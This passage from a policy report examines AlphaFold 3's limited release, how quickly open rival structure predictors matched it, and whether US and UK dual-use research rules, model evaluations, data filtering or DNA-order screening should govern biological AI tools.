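|---|---|---|---|
| **Code** | Pseudocode only | Inference code, for non-commercial use | Inference code, for any use |
| **Weights** | None | On request, for academics | On request, for non-commercial organisations |
| **Server** | 10 predictions a day, fixed list of small molecules | 20 a day | List of small molecules still limited |

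By June 2026 Google had put the code under the Apache 2.0 licence, which permits commercial use, but companies have to train their own weights. In April the request form for the weights still listed the older, non-commercial licence, which could easily confuse applicants about what is allowed.

Organisations that may apply for the weights include universities, research institutes, charities, news organisations and government bodies. Google aims to answer applications within two or three business days. Recipients may not use the model in research for a company, or use its predictions to train a similar structure predictor. These two rules protect a commercial lead but would make little difference to someone planning to misuse the model in secret.

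### How quickly other groups caught up

Other developers built their own versions of AlphaFold 3 without waiting for DeepMind to release its code. Around the time of the November release, the bioinformatics website CBIRT listed versions from the Chinese companies Baidu and ByteDance and from two smaller firms, Chai Discovery and Ligo Biosciences, though Ligo's had limited capabilities. The letter had estimated that a copy would take months, which was about right.

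Better copies followed in 2025. Scientists at the Massachusetts Institute of Technology released Boltz-2, an open-source model that also predicts how strongly a potential drug will bind to a protein. In October, AlQuraishi's consortium launched OpenFold3, which drug companies may use commercially. Both models nearly matched AlphaFold 3. Woody Sherman, who chairs OpenFold's executive committee, told Science News that developers of such models make many small technical choices that never appear in the code or the paper.

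In February 2026, 21 months after Nature published the AlphaFold 3 paper, ByteDance released Protenix-v1. According to *Benchmarking open-source tools for in silico antiviral drug discovery* (2026), the company describes it as the first open-source model to outperform AlphaFold 3 across a range of benchmarks with a similar model size and the same training data cutoff and computing budget per prediction.

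Biohub (2026), a research organisation co-founded by Priscilla Chan, released ESMFold2 in May. It was better than AlphaFold 3 at predicting how proteins bind to each other and how antibodies bind to their targets. Biohub's researchers also used it to design proteins that attach to five targets important in cancer and immunology. Between 36% and 88% of the smallest designs worked in laboratory tests, depending on the target. DeepMind had defended AlphaFold 3 partly by saying that it does not design molecules, but scientists can now download a more accurate predictor that has proved useful for designing proteins.

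By then Isomorphic had moved ahead again with IsoDDE. In the company's own tests on antibodies, the system produced high-quality predictions 2.3 times as often as AlphaFold 3. It also estimated how strongly small molecules bind more accurately than the leading physics-based methods, at a fraction of the cost. AlQuraishi compared the advance to "an AlphaFold4" but complained that outsiders knew nothing of the details. Jaderberg, by then Isomorphic's president, told Scientific American that the company had no plans to reveal how the system works. Isomorphic still called IsoDDE proprietary in November 2026, when it announced that it had raised $5 billion (Isomorphic Labs, 2026).

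An open competitor, OpenDDE, appeared five months after IsoDDE. Aureka AI Research describes it in *Folding, Reasoning, and Scaling with Open-source Drug Discovery Engine* (2026). On a set of recently published antibody structures, OpenDDE got 66.4% of the contacts at least roughly right, compared with 51.0% for ESMFold2. Aureka reports accuracy at IsoDDE's level, though its own comparison still shows a gap between the two. OpenDDE has nearly caught up with IsoDDE on antibodies, but its main tests cover nothing else, and Aureka plans to add predictions of binding strength later.

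### How long can withholding a model limit access?

Usable alternatives to AlphaFold 3 seem to have appeared after about six months, and better ones after about two years. These figures don't cleanly measure the effect of secrecy, because developers had detailed pseudocode from the first day and could read DeepMind's code from November 2024. But Aureka had very little information about IsoDDE's methods and still came close to its performance on antibodies in five months. A capable team may need little more than public data, enough computing power and the knowledge that somebody else has succeeded.

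The computing power needed to train these models is expensive. Aureka used 400 graphics processors for most of OpenDDE's training, and Wankowicz and colleagues had warned that universities were increasingly unable to afford such costs. Most academic scientists therefore have to wait for a well-funded group to give a comparable model away.

Private data might make a lead last longer, especially for drugs. Only about 2% of the public structures used to train AlphaFold 3 and OpenFold3 include a drug-like molecule, according to Robin Röhm, chief executive of the software company Apheris. Drug companies hold thousands more such structures, and five of them are using Apheris's platform to train a shared version of OpenFold3 without revealing their structures to each other. Nobody outside Isomorphic knows how much of IsoDDE's performance comes from private data. Gabriele Corso, who helped develop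 Boltz-2, doubts private data was essential, because his team keeps finding improvements with public data.

A delay of several months could still help biosecurity if people used it to test safeguards or improve the screening of DNA orders, but it would not keep the capability out of reach for long. If Google refuses to give someone AlphaFold 3's weights, that person can now download ESMFold2 instead.

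## Should structure-prediction tools come under dual-use oversight?

The US rules on dangerous pathogen research would not have stopped or delayed AlphaFold 3, and neither would the policy that replaced them in July 2026. Both apply mainly to people who take federal money and work with actual organisms or toxins, and DeepMind apparently did neither. This leaves a gap in oversight, but AlphaFold is a weak reason to close it. The case for mandatory review is much stronger for AI models that generate viral genomes or are trained on sensitive pathogen data, whoever funds them.

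### What the 2024 policy covered

On 6 May 2024, two days before DeepMind announced AlphaFold 3, the White House issued new rules on dual-use research, meaning research done for good ends whose results could also cause harm. These rules, the *United States Government Policy for Oversight of Dual Use Research of Concern* (2024), are often called the DURC/PEPP policy. PEPP stands for pathogens with enhanced pandemic potential, meaning pathogens that experiments have made more transmissible, more virulent or better able to evade immunity.

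A federally funded project fell into Category 1 if it met three tests. It had to involve an agent or toxin on a government list, such as Ebola virus or ricin. Experts had to see a non-trivial likelihood that it would lead to one of nine outcomes, such as a pathogen that spreads more easily or resists treatment. The institution or funding agency also had to judge that someone could misuse the results, with little or no modification, to pose a significant threat. Category 2 covered work likely to produce or use an enhanced or extinct pandemic pathogen, and this work also needed review by the funding agency's parent department.

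Neither category in the US government's oversight policy covered purely computational work, which the policy calls in silico research. In section 6.2.2, the government only encouraged institutions to review such research, whoever funded it, if it could produce models "directly enabling the design" of an enhanced pandemic pathogen or a new agent or toxin. The *Implementation Guidance for the United States Government Policy for Oversight* (2024) gives the example of a tool for predicting which genetic changes would make a pathogen more dangerous. Officials advised, but did not require, developers of such tools to consider publishing only part of their work, or none of it.

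### The order of May 2025 and the policy of July 2026

Institutions had prepared for the 2024 policy to take effect on 6 May 2025, according to the Congressional Research Service's *Recent Executive Actions Related to Gain-of-Function Research and Laboratory Biosafety*. The day before, President Trump signed Executive Order 14292, *Improving the Safety and Security of Biological Research* (2025), which does not mention AI. In it, he told officials to suspend federally funded "dangerous gain-of-function" research, which makes an infectious agent or toxin more harmful or transmissible, and to revise or replace the 2024 policy within 120 days.

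The US government issued the replacement, *United States Government Policy for Stopping High-Risk Life Sciences Research* (2026), on 20 July 2026, more than ten months late. It bars federal agencies from funding research that makes a biological agent more dangerous in any of seven ways, if the result could seriously harm society. An independent body reviews borderline proposals. Officials no longer use the list of pathogens and instead judge each project by its risk.

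The policy devotes one paragraph to computational research. Scientists may develop models and use them to design new biological agents, unless the work involves an "entity of concern". That means a country, or an institution or individual working outside the United States, that the government has listed as a concern. But the policy applies once a proposal includes plans to make or modify an agent in a way that meets the definition of dangerous research, even if the idea came from a computer. The White House science office will convene a group of agencies to monitor developments in AI and biology.

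The new policy is looser than the 2024 text in one respect, because it no longer asks institutions to assess the most worrying models. The exception for entities of concern is also an odd way to handle AI risk, since it depends on who does the work and has little to do with what the model can do. A US laboratory may use a federal grant to design a new agent on a computer, but no agency may fund a harmless protein-folding project that a listed foreign institution carries out abroad.

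### AlphaFold 3 under both policies

| | AlphaFold 3 | 2024 policy | 2026 policy |
|---|---|---|---|
| **Who paid?** | Companies owned by Alphabet | Binds federally funded research and, in part, other work at institutions with federal funding | Much the same |
| **Did anyone handle a biological agent?** | No | Both categories require one | The ban and the independent review require one |
| **Was the work only computational?** | Yes | Voluntary review if the model could directly enable the design of a dangerous agent | Allowed unless an entity of concern takes part |

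Any one of these answers would probably have kept AlphaFold 3 outside the binding rules. If a US university had built the same model with a federal grant, only the funding answer would change, because the developers would still have trained a program on structures that other people had already measured, without handling a virus or toxin.

The university's reviewers might have disagreed about whether the voluntary guidance applied, since AlphaFold 3 can help check a design but does not "directly" produce one. But a voluntary review would have involved weighing benefits against risks and deciding how to share the model, which is roughly what DeepMind did anyway.

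The rules are more relevant to AlphaFold's users. If a federally funded virologist used a prediction to plan changes that would make a virus more dangerous, either policy could apply to the experiment. Regulating the experiment is sensible for a structure predictor, because most of the difficult and dangerous work happens in the laboratory. However, this approach would not cover a weapons programme that doesn't apply for federal grants.

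### Why funding rules miss a London laboratory

Under the 2026 policy, an institution that breaks the rules can lose its federal life sciences funding and remain ineligible for up to five years. Universities depend on this money, so the government can also make them report risky work that other funders support. DeepMind does not depend on it in the same way. The US government "strongly" encourages institutions without federal funding to adopt similar oversight but does not require it, though it warns that not doing so may affect their chances of future grants and contracts.

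Officials know about the gap. In the 2025 order, Trump asked for a strategy within 180 days on dangerous research without federal funding, along with proposals for any new laws it required. More than 14 months later, the new policy still described further legislation as necessary and left the options to a working group. The order also concerned research "across the United States", so a law based on it might not cover work done in London.

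The British government is still deciding what to do. In its *UK Biological Security Strategy* (2026) implementation report, published in July, Keir Starmer's government said it planned to consider legislation "to proportionately mitigate dual-use risks from AI-enabled biological capabilities". UK Research and Innovation, the public funding body, has updated its statement on research that people could misuse. But the statement sets expectations only for the people and organisations that the body funds, so it has the same weakness as the American rules.

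In August, *UK plans safeguards to stop terrorists using AI for bioweapons* (The Star, 2026) reported that ministers were considering new biological weapons legislation and checks on synthetic DNA orders. Two months later, the government announced a laboratory that will use AI to strengthen Britain's defences against biological threats, with up to £300 million of public funding and company commitments (Cabinet Office, *Introducing the AI Biosecurity Lab*, 2026). None of these plans yet requires DeepMind to submit a model for review before releasing it.

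### The case for wider rules

Researchers at the Johns Hopkins Center for Health Security want governments to apply the lessons of dual-use oversight to AI. In *Dual-use capabilities of concern of biological AI models*, Pannu, Bloomfield and colleagues (2025) argue that these models are meant to speed up laboratory work or replace it with computation, so if an experiment is risky enough to need review, software that does the same job deserves attention too.

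One proposal would use the existing categories of dual-use research to decide which model abilities to test for, starting with those that could help cause a pandemic. Developers would test a model before releasing it, and would decide in advance what result counts as too dangerous and how they would respond. DeepMind published no such threshold for AlphaFold 3.

Bloomfield, Pannu and colleagues (2024), in *AI and biosecurity*, go further and propose giving a US agency the legal power to require an independent evaluation of certain models before release and to impose safety measures if necessary. They doubt that voluntary assessments are enough, because academics are under pressure to publish quickly, developers often lack expertise in biosecurity and nobody has agreed on standard tests. They want the requirement to apply regardless of who funds the work, and they cite AlphaFold as an example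 of a leading model from a private company. One precedent is that drug companies seeking US approval must run their human trials to ethical standards, even if they fund the trials entirely themselves.

The proposal covers only a narrow set of models, however. A model would qualify in one of two ways:

- **Scale:** its developers used very large amounts of computing power, for example more than 10²⁶ operations, to train it on very large amounts of biological data.
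- **Sensitive data:** its developers used less computing power but trained it on especially sensitive data that is not widely available, such as new data linking viruses' genes to their capacity for pandemic spread.

AlphaFold 3 almost certainly falls outside both groups. It was trained on public structures, and models of its kind use far less computing than the threshold. Aureka used 400 graphics processors for OpenDDE, a comparable model. If each performed 10¹⁵ operations a second without stopping, the 400 would need about eight years to reach 10²⁶ operations.

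A 2023 order by President Biden, which Trump revoked in January 2025, set a lower threshold for some biological models. Developers had to report models trained mainly on biological sequences if training used more than 10²³ operations. The same 400 processors could pass that threshold in three days, so a similar rule that also counted structural data might cover many structure predictors that no one has shown to be dangerous.

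AlphaFold 3 would probably have passed the kind of evaluation that Bloomfield and colleagues propose, which would test whether a model could plausibly help make a pathogen more transmissible, more virulent or better at evading immunity and medicines. They did not expect the models of 2024 to pose a substantial risk by these measures, and they want officials to favour openness by default. The main benefit of evaluating AlphaFold 3 would have been an independent check on DeepMind's judgement.

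### The case against

*The Age of AI in the Life Sciences* (2025), a report by the US National Academies, supports DeepMind's argument that the laboratory work remains difficult. It concluded that AI tools could help design relatively simple things such as toxins but could not yet design a new virus from scratch. It also stressed that someone would still have to make and test any design.

The evidence that these tools increase the danger is weak. *The Reality of AI and Biorisk*, a 2024 review by Aidan Peppin and colleagues, found that the research was at an early stage, often speculative and limited in its methods. The studies it examined did not show an immediate risk from either language models or biological tools. But few people had looked for one, and Pannu and colleagues knew of no published third-party biosecurity assessment of a model trained on biological sequences or structures.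 The lack of evidence is a good reason not to impose heavy restrictions, but it does not justify leaving the tools untested.

A security rule that kept code private would also hinder other researchers, as DeepMind's commercial restrictions on AlphaFold 3 did. Universities might struggle to apply such a rule, too, since some people who had to implement the 2024 policy already found it hard to tell which laboratory research it covered.

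Finally, national rules cannot control what developers abroad release. Bloomfield and colleagues examined 59 publications on biological AI models and found that 58% had an author in the United States and 14% had one in China. Of the 20 models that used the most computing power, 18 had a US author. This made the United States a promising place to start oversight in 2024. Since then, the Chinese company ByteDance has released an open model that outperforms AlphaFold 3, so American or British rules can no longer keep this level of structure prediction from anyone, though they might still delay access to new capabilities.

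### Predicting a shape and writing a genome

Some of these objections are weaker for genome language models, which learn from DNA sequences much as a chatbot learns from text and can write new ones. In September 2025, researchers at the Arc Institute and Stanford University reported that such models had written complete genomes for viruses that infect bacteria but not people, and that some of these viruses worked in the laboratory. The result made the National Academies' conclusion about virus design look dated within about six months of its publication.

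AlphaFold cannot do this. Developers have also been more cautious with genome models. The developers of Evo, an early one, excluded viruses that infect eukaryotes, the group that includes animals and plants, from its training data. DeepMind did not think AlphaFold 3 needed even the trial block on viral sequences that its server had used.

The Global Risk Index for AI-enabled Biological Tools, which the Centre for Long-Term Resilience and RAND Europe published in 2025, rates tools by how much their abilities could assist misuse, and it found wide differences between them. Such ratings are a better basis for regulation than a single rule for everything that might count as a biological design tool, and they would let officials concentrate on models that propose dangerous changes or write viral genomes.

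Structure predictors should not get a permanent exemption, because people can combine them with other tools. *Artificial intelligence and biosecurity* (2026), a review of the field, considers language models, protein models, genome models and automated laboratories together because each can speed up a different part of the research. A regulator might reasonably exempt AlphaFold 3 on its own but review a system that combines a structure predictor with a genome model and a robotic laboratory.

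### Controls on data and DNA

Governments could restrict access to the most sensitive training data instead of the models. Bloomfield, Berke and colleagues (2026) propose a framework under which most biological data would stay open. According to Axios' *AI's big biosecurity blind spot* (2026), the concern is mainly with data sets that link a virus's genetics to traits such as transmissibility or immune evasion. Restricting data would not affect AlphaFold 3, because its training structures are already public. It could limit later models, and a government can protect a new data set far more easily than it can recall a model people have downloaded.

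Developers can also filter sensitive material out of the data before training. *The Effectiveness and Durability of Pretraining Data Filtering in Protein Language Models* (Maiwald, McNeill and colleagues, 2026) tests this on models that learn patterns in amino acid sequences. The team, from the UK AI Security Institute, the University of Oxford and other institutions, trained models of five sizes, from 8 million to 3 billion parameters. They trained some on the full data set and others on data with viral proteins removed. The broadest filter removed all viral proteins and their close relatives, while the narrowest removed only those from viruses that infect humans.

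Filtering viral data out of the training set made the models worse at viral proteins, especially the larger models, and barely affected their performance on other proteins. When the models predicted how mutations affect a protein, moving from the smallest model to the largest improved their performance on viral proteins only 36% as much as it did without filtering (uncertainty range 13% to 60%). On other proteins, the improvement was 99% as large. Most of the loss on viral proteins came from one family, the retroviruses, so the average overstates the protection against other viruses.

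The results are less encouraging for structure prediction. In the closest test, models had to identify which distant parts of a protein chain touch each other. Filtering reduced the largest model's precision on viral proteins by only 2.8 percentage points. The protection also doesn't last if the developer releases the weights, because Maiwald and colleagues could restore most of the lost performance with modest resources. The *International AI Safety Report 2026* (2026) describes filtering as promising for general-purpose AI but warns that it can be expensive, make mistakes and reduce data quality. For AlphaFold, filtering looks like a poor trade-off because vaccine researchers need good predictions of viral proteins.

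Screening DNA orders is a better fit for dual-use oversight than structure-prediction tools are. Suppliers can check an order, and the customer's reasons for placing it, whether the customer used AlphaFold Server, a downloaded copy, a foreign alternative or no AI. Franz, Hovde and Weathers (2026), in *Competitive Compliance*, cite an analysis for the UK that put the security benefits at about £3.50 for every £1 spent, and they expect broadly similar results in the United States.

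No country legally required such screening in 2024, according to Bloomfield and colleagues. In his 2025 order, Trump told officials to revise the US screening framework within 90 days and to ensure that federally funded researchers buy from suppliers that follow it. The purchasing requirement would not cover private buyers. In June 2026 the chief executives of OpenAI and Anthropic, Sam Altman and Dario Amodei, joined scientists in calling for mandatory screening and record-keeping, according to Nextgov's *White House's new high-risk life sciences policy calls for monitoring AI dangers*. The UK government plans to decide by mid-2027 whether to turn its voluntary guidance into law.

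Bloomfield and colleagues strongly support screening but also want governments to evaluate advanced models, because some dangerous orders could escape detection. DeepMind acknowledges that AI-assisted design is making screening less reliable, so suppliers would have to keep improving their checks even if the law required screening.
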